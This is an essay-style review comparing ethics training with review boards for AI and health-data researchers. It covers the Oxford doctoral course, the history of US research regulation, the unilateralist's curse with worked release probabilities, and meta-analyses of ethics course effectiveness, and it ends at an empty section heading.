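# Research ethics education as a model for AI researchers: trained judgement compared with review boards

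## The proposal to train AI researchers in ethics, and the two systems it compares

Review and training are the two main ways of controlling scientists' conduct. In review, a committee examines a planned study and must approve it, or at least advise on it, before the work starts. Americans call this committee an institutional review board (IRB) and most other countries call it a research ethics committee. The term "review board" covers both. In training, universities teach researchers to handle ethical questions themselves. American funders call this training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR), and it covers two subjects. Research integrity means honesty and reliability in doing and reporting research, such as not inventing data or plagiarising. Research ethics deals with the moral questions that research raises for participants and society, such as consent and harm.

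*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, a short paper by four Oxford researchers (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020), argues for relying more on training in AI research. It argues that boards that review medical and social research often lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI project, and that companies fund their own ethics committees, which may have a conflict of interest. Others had already proposed putting data scientists on boards, giving board members specialist training, and making company committees more open and accountable. Yuan and colleagues object that all of these leave the ethical thinking to a committee. They want researchers to do it themselves from the first sketch of a project, so that the work is "ethical by design".

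The proposal is that responsibility should not lie "purely in the hands" of committees. It does not call for abolishing review, and its proponents expect better-trained researchers to make review easier. Replacing boards with training would need a further argument.

Both criticisms come from Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI-driven health research*, which Nina Hallowell, one of the four Oxford authors, also co-wrote. Friesen's group concluded instead that the boards should be kept and adapted. Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, explained the recommendations in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. She said board members should have clear authority over approval and should decide openly, whereas many of the new boards in technology companies are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public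 view". Review should depend on a project's risk and uncertainty, not on whether it counts as "research", as it does now. Friesen concedes that regulators, not individual boards, would have to make that last change.

The complaint that review boards lack expertise has fairly wide support, though most of it is opinion. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, reviewed 28 articles from 2016 to 2021 and found that the literature often describes boards as lacking the knowledge and tools to assess AI. The articles mostly report boards' difficulties rather than test their decisions. Boards that lack expertise can also be too cautious. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, one researcher complained that boards seemed to be "trying to be too safe".

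Yuan and colleagues leave out a limit of review boards that may matter more for AI than either fault. Boards weigh a study's direct effects on its participants, but Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that they pay much less attention to what others later do with the results. The political scientist Margaret Levi went further, telling Relias Media that the law forbids American boards to consider downstream consequences. Yet much of the danger in AI research comes from later use. A good deal of this research is dual-use, meaning that people do it for good purposes but others could use its results or tools to cause serious harm. Even a board with perfect technical knowledge would not consider that harm under its present remit.

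### The Oxford course

The paper's example of the alternative is Oxford's doctoral programme in health data science. It lasts four years, and its students come mainly from mathematics, statistics and computer science.

The students first attend three lecture courses. One covers data protection law and data governance. Another covers current disputes in the ethics of data science, including algorithmic bias, data sharing, misuse and environmental impact. The third, on responsible research and innovation, gives students a framework for testing whether their own ideas are ethically sound. In the first year, each student then applies this teaching in two group "data challenges" and two individual projects. For each one, students must present an assessment of its ethical impact, covering the benefits and harms, how to increase the benefits and reduce the harms, and the wider effect on society.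 Halfway through the second year, they present the same kind of assessment of their doctoral research to their supervisors and class.

Much of the classroom work is judgement-based training, in which people practise reasoning through cases that have no settled answer. Rule-based training teaches regulations, codes and procedures and tests whether people know them; the data protection lectures are closer to this. In one class the teachers presented two case studies, adapted from real projects, and asked students to imagine themselves as the researchers. The students had to break down the problem, identify their own assumptions and say where these were weak, but they did not have to agree on a solution.

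As evidence that the course works, Yuan and colleagues print reflections by two second-year students. One student sorts ethical questions by the stage at which they arise: design, development or deployment. Even the choice of code-sharing tool can matter, since a researcher who uploads login credentials by mistake may expose participants' data to anyone online. The other student places problems on a scale of ethical clarity. Consent for the use of identifiable data is at the clear end, because rules exist. Whether to tell participants about a disease that a study happens to detect is less clear, but researchers clearly should settle a policy in advance and explain it when they ask for consent. A Stanford study that trained neural networks to infer sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites is further along the scale. The researchers warned that others could misuse the technology,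 but they had not obtained consent from the people in the photographs, and the attention their study drew may have sped up that misuse.

For the least clear cases, the students propose "being reasonable", which combines ethical instinct, informed agreement among peers, awareness of cultural norms, and an effort to limit harm and promote benefit. They admit that this is subjective and rests on the value judgements of trained researchers. This reliance on judgement is the crux of the proposal, because a person with poor judgement will also feel reasonable.

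The reflections are thoughtful, but they are weak evidence. The paper's first two authors were second-year students on the programme, Hallowell oversaw its ethics training, and Federica Lucivero co-organised one of the lecture courses. So everyone who assessed the teaching had either taken it or provided it. Nobody measured the students before the course or compared them with students who had not taken it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to be seen whether the students become ethically responsible researchers.

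They concede other limits. The scheme depends on good, unbiased teaching, which somebody would have to check, and new committees to check it might bring back the problems that training was supposed to avoid. Teachers cannot be sure that every student will come away wanting to do research ethically. The courses also cost money and take time.

No published evaluation of the Oxford course seems to have followed. Funders did renew the programme itself, with £10 million to train 58 doctoral students over five years, according to the Big Data Institute's *Centre for Doctoral Training in Healthcare Data Science funding renewed*. Each of the first two terms now opens with a week of training in ethics, responsible research and collaborative working, according to the institute's *EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Healthcare Data Science*. The institute also requires every student to address ethics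 in the dissertation. Doherty, Eyre and Nichols, who describe the data challenges, quote comments from five students, all favourable and none mentioning ethics.

The teaching of AI ethics has spread faster than good methods of assessing it. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026), a study of 36 prominent American health AI programmes, found that they now widely teach ethics but rarely teach how clinical data are produced. A systematic review, *AI ethics education*, found that many courses do not use well-supported methods to assess what students learn.

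### How review and training became compulsory

Review boards are the older system. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, dates the first American guidelines to 1953, when the Clinical Research Center at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued them. In 1966 the NIH extended its policy to outside institutions it funded. The health department turned the policy into regulations in 1974, the same year Congress set up a national commission on the protection of human subjects. The commission's work led to a revision of the regulations, and in 1991 fifteen federal agencies adopted a slightly altered version, known since then as the Common Rule.

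The rule puts three principles into practice: respect for persons, through informed consent; beneficence, through weighing risks against benefits; and justice, through fair selection of participants. It applies only to research with human subjects. Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide for researchers, defines a human subject as an identifiable living person who receives the intervention under study or whose identified data or specimens researchers use. Researchers must obtain informed consent if a study poses more than minimal risk; otherwise, a board may waive or alter the requirement. Trials of AI systems that use only de-identified data can be exempt from review. A team that trains a model without any participants usually won't need board review either.

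Some organisations have filled part of the gap voluntarily. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019, both outside the official framework, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023).

Compulsory training came later and grew out of worries about misconduct, which US regulations define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The NIH published its first notice on the subject on 22 December 1989, telling universities that applied for training grants to describe their teaching in responsible conduct. From 1994 the agency sent back applications that had no plan. NIH's *Update on the Requirement for Instruction in the Responsible Conduct of Research* (2009) set most of the current terms. Trainees must receive instruction at least once in each career stage and at least every four years. The NIH expects substantial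 face-to-face discussion, does not normally accept online courses alone, and suggests at least eight contact hours. NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, treats eight hours as a minimum in its *Responsible Conduct of Research* procedure. NIH's *FY 2022 Updated Guidance* (2022) allowed video conferencing, though not as the only format, and added topics such as secure data use.

The agency enforces these requirements through the plan. A university whose plan is unacceptable gets no money until it submits an acceptable one, but the plan does not affect the application's score. The NIH expects universities to keep records of who attended but does not routinely ask to see them. None of these checks covers what people do after the course.

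The 2009 list of topics also limits what one can infer for AI. It has nine entries, including conflicts of interest, peer review, authorship, data management and misconduct. Only the ninth deals with the effects of science on society. A study of whether such training works will therefore mostly measure research integrity, while the worry about AI research is largely about research ethics.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of American computer science. In 2007 Congress passed a law, now in the U.S. Code's *Responsible conduct of research* (2022), that required universities applying to the NSF to describe a plan for training the students and postdoctoral researchers on a project. The requirement took effect in 2010, and a 2022 amendment extended it to faculty and other senior staff. According to Columbia University's *NSF RECR Training Requirement*, the extension applies to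 proposals from 31 July 2023. The amendment also required the training to cover mentoring, threats to research security, and the federal rules on export control and disclosure. In July 2026 the NSF proposed specifying more of the content. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, reports that the draft would also replace the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", which refers to risky experiments in biology.

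So the law leaves each university to decide what counts as appropriate training, and an hour on export forms can count towards the same mandate as an hour spent debating a hard case. Both mandates apply only to federally funded research, so they do not cover a researcher at an AI company with no federal funding.

### From noticing a problem to acting on it

Any claim that training improves conduct assumes that what people learn in the classroom changes what they do in the laboratory. The most familiar account of how this happens comes from the American psychologist James Rest, who in the 1980s divided moral behaviour into four steps. A person must notice that a situation raises a moral problem (awareness), work out what would be right (reasoning), put doing it ahead of other aims such as money or career (motivation), and carry it through despite obstacles (action). Failure at any step is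 enough to prevent moral behaviour, so improvement in one may not change what the person does.

Suppose a doctoral student has trained a model on photographs from a dating site. Awareness means noticing that the people pictured never agreed to this. Reasoning means weighing their interests against the value of the finding, and perhaps concluding that the work should stop. Motivation affects whether the student puts that conclusion ahead of a publication they need for a job. Action means telling the supervisor, and holding firm when the supervisor disagrees.

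The Oxford exercises work mostly on the first two steps, teaching students to spot problems and to build and criticise arguments about them. Yuan and colleagues have doubts about motivation, since they cannot promise that students will leave wanting to act well. Teachers of responsible conduct have divided their task similarly. The philosopher Michael Davis lists four goals for it, which the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) gives as ethical sensitivity, knowledge, judgement and commitment. A written test can cover the first three, but commitment is much harder to examine.

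With a review board, other people do much of the work of noticing ethical problems and reasoning about them, and the researcher's motivation matters less because the study cannot start without approval. The board still relies on self-assessment, the researcher's own decision about whether a project raises concerns, at least when someone must choose whether to submit the project and how frankly to describe it. AI work that no board has to see relies on self-assessment alone.

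### The comparison that would settle it

Yuan and colleagues hoped that the spread of ethics teaching would let later researchers compare approaches empirically. A decisive study would take similar researchers, such as doctoral students in AI groups at several universities, and randomly assign some groups to a judgement-based course, some to review by a board that understands the technology, some to both, and some to neither. It would include both together because the Oxford proposal adds training to review. It would then record what the researchers did, rather than what they know, believe or say they would do. The measures would include whether they had consent for their data, whether they reported a flaw that delayed a paper, and whether they released a model that outside experts judged dangerous without knowing which group the researchers were in.

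Where the Common Rule applies, nobody could lawfully withhold review for an experiment. But much AI research falls outside the rule, so a university could run the trial there without breaking it. Measuring the results would be harder, because serious harm is rare and conduct is difficult to observe. Michael Kalichman, a specialist in teaching research ethics, considers it unknowable whether courses reduce misconduct or increase responsible behaviour, and would judge them by ethical decision-making instead.

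Nobody seems to have run such a trial. According to the National Academies, most evaluations of ethics courses have measured decision-making or knowledge. SACHRP would judge review boards by inspections, accreditation and staff training, which it acknowledges are proxies for how well the boards protect people.

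## Arguments for and against relying on researchers' own judgement

Medicine debated how much discretion to leave researchers long before AI research did. Moreno (2001), in *Protectionism in Research Involving Human Subjects*, distinguishes three positions. Under weak protectionism, researchers follow their own judgement and treat codes as guidelines. Moderate protectionism leaves them some discretion within a framework of rules. Strong protectionism leaves them little, and an outside party may monitor the work during the study. American clinical research was weakly protectionist until the mid-1960s, and today's combination of informed consent and prior review is moderate. The Oxford proposal keeps the boards but returns some responsibility to researchers.

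### Beecher's conscientious investigator

Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthesiologist, did much to expose unethical medical research in the United States, but he still thought a good researcher protected patients better than rules could. In 1965 he told a group of journalists that ethical breaches in experiments on people were "almost, one fears, universal", and gave 18 examples. Some colleagues accused him of breaking professional etiquette. A leading medical journal rejected his written version, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1966, with 22 examples from researchers at respected institutions. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, credit the paper with a significant part in bringing about federal rules.

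Beecher had not wanted those rules. He named two main protections for a research subject. One was informed consent, which he doubted anyone could fully obtain. The other, which he called "the more reliable safeguard", was an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator. He did not advocate review committees either. In 1961, when the US Army wrote a version of the Nuremberg Code into its research contracts, Beecher and other Harvard administrators persuaded it to call the provisions "guidelines" in Harvard's contracts. According to PRIM&R's *Beecher's Bombshell*, the sociologist Laura Stark thinks he wanted to reform researchers' priorities while keeping decisions among professional peers.

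Beecher had a good reason for his view. A patient consents once, usually without understanding the science, while the investigator understands the risks and is there when something goes wrong. But his own evidence counts against him, because the researchers behind his 22 examples had training and prestige, and neither had been enough to prevent ethical failures. To defend his conclusion, Beecher had to assume that these researchers lacked a conscience that medicine could find or cultivate in others.

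His own record makes this harder to believe. Between 1952 and 1954 he directed an Army-sponsored project that gave hallucinogens to healthy volunteers without their full knowledge or consent. In 1965 he admitted that people could have criticised past work in his laboratory on ethical grounds. Louis Lasagna, his assistant on the project, also defended the researcher's discretion, writing in 1971 that "for the ethical, experienced investigator no laws are needed" and that laws would not help with the unscrupulous and incompetent. That leaves out everyone in between, such as a decent and able researcher who is mistaken or under pressure. Lasagna may have been one of them, since he told an interviewer in 1994 that he looked back on the drug study "not with pride".

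Moreno thinks the Tuskegee syphilis study, which became a public scandal in 1972, made it much harder to defend relying on researchers' own judgement. The men in the study were not informed participants, and a federal panel concluded that the researchers should have offered them penicillin by 1953. The researchers did not correct this in the nearly two decades that followed.

Still, the Tuskegee study and Beecher's examples show what researchers did without much ethics teaching. Course evaluations could help to show whether teaching improves the people in the middle whom Lasagna left out.

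### Ethics on the form and ethics during the work

Another argument for judgement is that committees cannot see the decisions researchers face during a study. Guillemin and Gillam (2004), in *Ethics, reflexivity, and "Ethically important moments" in research*, distinguish two dimensions of research ethics: procedural ethics, which is the work of satisfying a committee before a study starts, and ethics in practice, which consists of the decisions that come up once the study is under way. In their example, an interview participant unexpectedly discloses something distressing, and the researcher has to decide at once whether to stop, carry on or offer help. The committee's form cannot settle this because nobody knew it would happen. *If you didn’t laugh, you’d cry*, an article on the emotional strain of fieldwork, repeats their point that committees cannot observe such moments, let alone regulate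 them.

While studying the underground earnings of people in a Chicago housing project, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh naively showed some of his notes to two powerful residents, who used them to extort more money from their neighbours. Schrag (2011) retells the episode in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, which argues that review before fieldwork misses the problems that matter. The episode also shows that a researcher's judgement can fail when nobody else is there to correct it.

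Guillemin and Gillam's distinction is a strong reason to train researchers but a weak reason to drop review, because it shows only that approval is not enough. Judgement would be enough only if researchers handled unplanned moments well, and *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* notes that many frontline researchers lack confidence in their own training for this. *Reconsidering ‘ethics’ and ‘quality’ in healthcare research* proposes a middle course, in which the board keeps its power to block a study but acts more like a critical reader who helps researchers think problems through as they arise.

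In AI research, the case for relying on researchers' own judgement is stronger for some decisions than for others. A team may discover halfway through a project that its model repeats private text from the training data, and no earlier approval would have covered that. But the team knows in advance that release is coming, and somebody else can review the finished work first. Schrag suggests something similar for social science, where an outside reader could check a draft for harm to identifiable people before publication. If the worst harms of AI research come from release, committees' inability to foresee everything is a reason to hold the review later.

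Evidence that training improves researchers' judgement would have to show that trained researchers notice unplanned ethical problems more often than untrained researchers do, and handle them better. Such evidence is hard to collect because usually only the researcher knows that a problem arose.

### Handing responsibility to the committee

Some critics think compulsory approval weakens the judgement it is supposed to support. The sociologist Gresham Sykes reported this worry in 1967, when American ethics review committees were new. Sykes wrote that a committee might become a rubber stamp and that "effective responsibility cannot be equated with a signature on a piece of paper".

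*Making researchers moral* (Johnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) argues against a review system built on distrust of researchers. People usually justify review by pointing to past atrocities, but Johnsson and colleagues doubt that such a system is a necessary or efficient way to prevent new ones. Review also depends on applicants' honesty and moral judgement, the qualities the system calls into question, and guidelines help only people who already have enough judgement to apply them. Finally, the system may erode that judgement, as researchers learn to look only at the issues on the form, act for the sake of incentives, and come to feel that ethics has little to do with them. Johnsson and colleagues think this long-term loss of moral competence could do far more harm than the misconduct that prompts tighter control. The philosopher Segerdahl (2014), summarising the article, writes that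 under such a system people "become what they are feared being". He adds that the article opposes the distrust that makes guidelines, review and consent ever more formal, and does not reject these practices themselves.

Ethics committees have to rely on what researchers tell them. Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University told his committee that his survey of deaths in Iraq would not collect names, but the data forms had a space for them. However, the written protocol made his responsibility clearer and let the university hold him to account. It suspended his right to lead studies involving human subjects.

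The support so far for the claim that approval generally dulls people's sense of responsibility is mostly testimony. The sociologist Charles Bosk, whom Schrag quotes, thinks review has dulled ethnographers' ability to make sense of the ethical problems in their work. Others see some effect in the opposite direction. Guillemin and Gillam grant that the requirements remind researchers of the importance of good practice. Shore (2024) criticises the bureaucracy in *The bureaucratization of ethical integrity* but accepts that committees remind researchers that their actions have consequences for participants. A study could test the claim by giving the same unexpected ethical problem to researchers who have just been through review and to similar researchers who have not, and comparing how many in each group notice it.

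Compulsory courses may carry the same risk, because a researcher with a certificate can feel that the ethical questions are settled, just as one with an approval letter can. Schrag complains of afternoons lost to online training unrelated to the researcher's problems. He prefers courses designed for each discipline. He mentions that the University of Pennsylvania excuses researchers who complete such a course from spelling out every detail of some kinds of study, so training already replaces part of review there.

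### Researchers as judges in their own case

The most familiar objection to self-assessment is that researchers gain from going ahead. Finishing a project brings a publication, a degree or a grant, which they usually forgo if they cancel it. Even well-meaning researchers therefore have a conflict of interest that can distort their decision.

Even an honest researcher may not notice the distortion. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden and found that, on average, they rated themselves as better than others in their field at following good research practice, and their own field as better than other fields. Perhaps the people who answered really were more careful than those who did not, but that cannot explain why respondents in each field rated it above the rest. The lapses in question are seldom scandalous, and Linköping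 University (2024) describes them as involving everyday procedures, such as how researchers share results and report data.

The survey asked for general self-ratings, not judgements of a particular project in which the respondent had a stake, so it supports the objection only indirectly. Ratings were also most inflated in medicine, where ethics review is most established. A survey taken at one time cannot show what caused this pattern, though Johnsson and colleagues might see it as a sign that review breeds complacency.

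The objection also assumes that review boards are less biased than researchers, which *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond* gives reasons to doubt. Most members of an American board work at the institution that wants the funding, and by all reports these insiders dominate the discussion. They have to keep working with the colleagues they turn down. Most are researchers themselves, so any standard they set will later apply to their own work. Such a board removes the applicant's personal stake from the decision, but its members still share the profession's interests.

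Settling whether to rely on researchers' own judgement would require having the same projects judged by the researchers themselves, a board of colleagues, and outsiders with nothing to gain. If training helps, trained researchers' decisions about their own work should move closer to the outsiders'.

### One mistaken person can act for everyone

The last objection would hold even if every researcher were honest and unbiased. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any single member can take a step that affects everyone. All want what is best, but each estimates the value of the step with some error. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples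 is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

Suppose ten researchers can each release the same result, and releasing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each researcher's estimate of that value has an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher releases the result if the estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. Each researcher alone would therefore be right 84% of the time, but the chance that all ten hold back is only about 18%, so at least one releases the result about 82% of the time. With four researchers, the figure is already about 50%.

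Training that halved the size of everyone's errors would help a great deal, cutting each researcher's chance of going wrong to 2.3% and the chance of a release to 21%. Requiring a majority of at least six to agree before release would cut the chance of a release to about 0.2%, even without the training. Training alone would have to shrink errors by more than 70% to match that.

The curse also applies when any one person can block a good result. If the result has a true value of +1, each of the ten mistakenly objects 16% of the time, so the group blocks it 82% of the time. Something like this can happen when a study needs approval from several boards and any of them can refuse. A majority rule would block the good result only about 1.3% of the time.

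The table works out the same example under other rules. The last column adds a bias that all ten share, which raises every estimate by 1.5.

| Rule for release | Harmful result released | Good result held back | Harmful result released, with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 82% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Any one may release, and training has halved the error | 21% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
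| Any one may release, but only on an estimate above 1 | 21% | 0.1% | 98% |
| One chosen person decides for all | 16% | 16% | 69% |
| At least six must agree | 0.2% | 1.3% | 83% |
| All ten must agree | under 0.1% | 82% | 2.5% |

A single gatekeeper who judges no better than the ten researchers cuts the risk of a mistaken release from 82% to 16%, because only one decision can go wrong. A review board could therefore help without any special expertise, but this benefit depends on one board deciding for everyone. If the researchers work at ten universities, each with its own board, the unilateralist's curse partly returns. Suppose each board judges no better than a single researcher, and its errors are independent of the researcher's. A mistaken release then requires both to be wrong at the same university, and this happens at one or more of the ten about 23% of the time. Halving the size of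 the researchers' errors through training has almost the same effect. Combining this training with the separate boards brings the risk under 4%.

Training could also teach researchers about the curse, so that they demand a larger margin before they act alone. The third row of the table assumes they do this but are no more accurate than before. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case where the possible values and the errors are equally spread, the margin should be 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. They doubt that real people could do such sums, and a researcher would need to know roughly how many others could release the same result. They also suggest simpler rules, such as releasing only if you think most of the people in your position would agree. A course could teach that rule in an afternoon, but researchers might not keep to it when they felt sure they were right.

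Beecher himself is a good example of what such a rule might prevent. Some of his colleagues thought he should not air his charges in public, and one journal turned his paper down, but he needed only one other to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out well and forget the rest, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. Including outsiders matters for AI because a vote among only those able to release a dangerous model would leave out people who thought the work a bad idea and never learned to do it, which would tilt the vote towards release.

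Shared bias is a more serious problem for group decisions. The model leaves it out, and Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. If everyone overrates the result by 1, each researcher errs half the time and the majority releases it 38% of the time, up from 0.2% without the bias. If everyone overrates it by 1.5, the majority releases it 83% of the time, about as often as the lone optimist did at the start. The vote then does worse than one person picked at random, because pooling opinions cancels the random errors but not the bias. Training that only makes people more consistent also leaves the bias in place. With a bias of 1.5, halving the random error raises each researcher's chance of a wrong release from 69% to 84%.

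Researchers in one field read the same papers and compete for the same rewards, and the Swedish survey suggests that they share a flattering view of their own field, so some common bias seems likely. The comparison between training and review depends largely on the size of that bias. If researchers' mistakes are mostly independent, better judgement and almost any form of joint decision will both help. If the mistakes are mostly shared, only teaching that corrects the bias or reviewers who do not have it will help. One could estimate the mix by asking many researchers and outside experts to judge the same past releases whose consequences are now known, and checking whether the researchers who misjudged a case all erred in the same direction.

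## Course evaluations: teaching judgement compared with teaching rules

If researchers share a flattering view of their field, a course that only teaches the rules probably won't change that view. In the 2000s, Michael Mumford, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, and his colleagues built a course around a method they call sensemaking, which tries to change how researchers think through ethical problems, including how much they trust themselves. The Oklahoma group has also pooled evaluations of other people's courses, so much of the evidence on teaching judgement comes from people who have their own course to compare.

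### What students practise

Mumford and Antes, in *Current Issues and Directions in Ethics Instruction for Scientists and Engineers*, describe the theory behind the course. Ethical problems in research are usually ambiguous work problems with something to lose on every side. A researcher first frames the problem, drawing on codes of conduct, beliefs about its cause, and personal and career goals. Emotions come in once the researcher sees that something is at stake. The researcher then forecasts the results of different actions, compares these forecasts with past experience, makes sense of the situation and decides. An early mistake, such as framing a consent problem as a recruitment problem, will distort the later steps.

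Students practise seven strategies for doing this better: recognising their circumstances, seeking outside help, questioning their own judgement, dealing with emotions, anticipating consequences, analysing their own motives and considering other people's perspectives. Most of these concern awareness and reasoning, the first two of Rest's four steps, but the work on emotions and motives at least touches on the third, motivation.

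The course has ten blocks and takes about 16 hours over two days. Students do the first block alone beforehand, reading a packet of research guidelines and applying it to four cases. In class, instructors briefly introduce each idea and then move on to exercises. On the first day, students take a test of ethical decision-making, see a demonstration of how people overrate themselves, and watch a film about Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. They also predict how they would act in a dilemma. Later that day, they apply the strategies to the Baltimore affair, a long dispute over whether a co-author of the Nobel laureate David Baltimore had falsified data. The dispute ended when an appeals panel cleared her.

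Between the two days, students look up the guidelines of their own field. The second day is mostly role play and group cases, one of them about the drug industry. In the last block, students return to the Baltimore affair, with added plot twists, and then take a second version of the test. Oklahoma decided to require the course for all its graduate students, at an estimated cost of $100 each.

### One case, taught two ways

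In *Sensemaking Approach to Ethics Instruction*, Mumford (2009) showed a meeting of graduate deans a sample question from the test. In the question, Dr Cedar, a young psychologist with an early-career grant, suspects that some children are genetically more susceptible to violence on television. He plans to observe and interview schoolchildren and take a cheek swab from each for DNA analysis. He is writing the consent form for the parents and worries that too much detail will put them off.

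A student using the seven strategies might start with the circumstances. Cedar needs enough children for the study to work, but the decision belongs to the parents, and the principle at issue is informed consent. The student might then consider Cedar's motives. His first big grant depends on recruitment, which gives him a reason to believe that the risks are trivial, so he should question that belief. He is also anxious, and a vaguer form would relieve the anxiety fastest. The parents may mind the swab much less than the fact that a laboratory will hold genetic data bearing on their child's aggression. A parent who discovers this later could withdraw the child and warn other families, so the vague form might lose Cedar more participants than a frank one. He could also ask for help from his senior collaborator or from someone who has recruited families for genetic research.

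Many universities use self-paced online courses, in which a researcher reads a few screens and answers a quiz. A rule-based module on consent would explain that American regulations require researchers to describe any reasonably foreseeable risks and forbid them to pressure people into taking part. The quiz might then ask a question with one right answer, such as whether an investigator may leave out a foreseeable risk because it is small. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, give a real example from another course, which asked students to pick the item on a list that does not count as a contribution to a paper.

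The rule helps Cedar a lot because it stops him from playing down the risks, which is probably the worst thing he could do. It does not cover how to explain a genetic study of aggression to a nervous parent, or whether he may write again to parents who have already said no.

The Oklahoma test is meant to measure how well people handle that remainder. It offers eight responses to Cedar's problem, most of which a decent researcher might try, and the student chooses the best two. Cedar could reuse the wording of an earlier study, put parents in touch with past participants, or telephone parents to explain why their child's participation matters. He could write to parents who refuse and assure them that the risks are minimal. He could mention the minor risks next to the benefits, list every conceivable risk, enclose a handout that answers common questions, or play the risks down.

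The test's designers rate each response in advance for how ethical it is, and the ratings of the student's two choices produce the score. They also label the strategy behind each response, so the choices show whether the student tends, for example, to seek help or to think about consequences. The questions cover data management, study conduct, professional practices, and business practices such as handling conflicts of interest. Different fields have their own versions of the test. A student who chose the handout and the balanced description of risks would presumably do well on the Cedar question. But one could also defend listing every risk, and the score for that choice would depend on how ethical the designers judged it to be.

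### How much students gain

Evaluators usually express a gain as an effect size, which is the difference a course makes divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An effect size of 0.5 would move an average student to about the 69th percentile.

The sensemaking course produced large gains on its own test. Mumford, Connelly and colleagues (2008), in *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*, tested 59 doctoral students in the biological and social sciences before and after the course. Their scores rose by between 0.49 (business practices) and 1.46 (study conduct). A second group of 29 people in engineering, computer science and meteorology gained between 0.53 and 1.82. The average gain across both groups and all four areas was 0.91, according to Mumford's 2017 review for the National Academies, *Assessing the Effectiveness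 of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*. When his team instead counted how many students reached a pass mark set by experts, the average effect was 1.4.

The course probably adds less than those figures suggest. Mumford's team compared each group's scores before and after the course, so any benefit from having seen a similar test two days earlier counts as a gain from the course. The course also teaches the strategies that the test rewards, and the same people designed both. Even so, not every result favoured the course, as the engineers became less likely, by 0.65, to choose responses that involved seeking help.

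### What the pooled evaluations found

In 2009 the Oklahoma group, with Alison Antes as lead author, published a meta-analysis that combined evaluations of 26 ethics programmes in the sciences, with 3,041 participants. The average effect was 0.42, which Mumford considers weak. Courses that taught people how to make decisions averaged 0.52, compared with 0.17 for courses that tried to raise students' general level of moral development.

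The table gives the average effects Mumford and Antes report for courses with and without particular features. The number of results behind each average is in brackets.

| Feature | Courses with it | Courses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies for making decisions | 0.52 (13) | 0.22 (7) |
| Common errors in reasoning | 0.57 (9) | 0.33 (10) |
| Based on cases, not classroom teaching | 0.53 (9) | 0.36 (8) |
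| Separate seminar, not part of another course | 0.51 (15) | 0.37 (11) |
| High interaction, compared with low | 0.63 (7) | 0.05 (4) |
| Specific ethical topics and standards | 0.48 (16) | −0.11 (4) |
| Voluntary, not mandatory | 0.53 (10) | 0.32 (13) |

Most of the results in the table favour judgement-based training, but those for topics and standards do not fit this pattern neatly. Four programmes taught no specific ethical content, and on average their students got slightly worse. Good features also tend to occur together. A keen teacher who runs a separate seminar is likely to use cases and encourage discussion, and 26 programmes are too few to show which of these helps students learn. The comparison between voluntary and mandatory courses is also hard to interpret, because people who choose an ethics course may be readier to learn from it.

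Poor evaluation design does not seem to explain the gains, since the better-designed evaluations found larger effects (0.65) than the poorly designed ones (0.16). Effects also varied with the investigators' field, averaging 0.80 for courses evaluated by psychologists and 0.38 for those evaluated by health researchers. Psychologists may teach ethics better, or they may be better at choosing a test that matches what they taught. Mumford and Antes note that effects were larger when the test matched the teaching.

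In 2017 Logan Watts, Mumford and others pooled a larger set of 66 studies covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. They found effect sizes of 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. An average student would rise to about the 78th percentile in knowledge but only to the 60th in moral judgement. The ability to reason well about a dilemma develops more slowly than knowledge of a rule on authorship, which teachers can convey in an afternoon.

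Averages that mix tests of knowledge with tests of judgement can mislead. Watts's team found that courses of under eight hours did better (0.61) than courses of 16 hours or more (0.39). Katsarov and colleagues suspect that many of the short courses tested knowledge and many of the long ones tested judgement, which would make short courses look better than they are. When they pooled all outcomes but allowed for these differences, courses of five to ten hours did better than shorter ones, and going beyond ten hours added little. This mildly supports the NIH's suggested minimum of eight hours.

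Watts, Mulhearn and colleagues (2017) reported in *Modeling the Instructional Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Education*, a companion analysis of 235 courses, that a handful of course features explained about 85% of the variation in how well courses worked. A statistical model can fit past courses closely and still predict new ones badly, so a university that adopted those features could not count on the same result.

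### Practising a decision and discussing one

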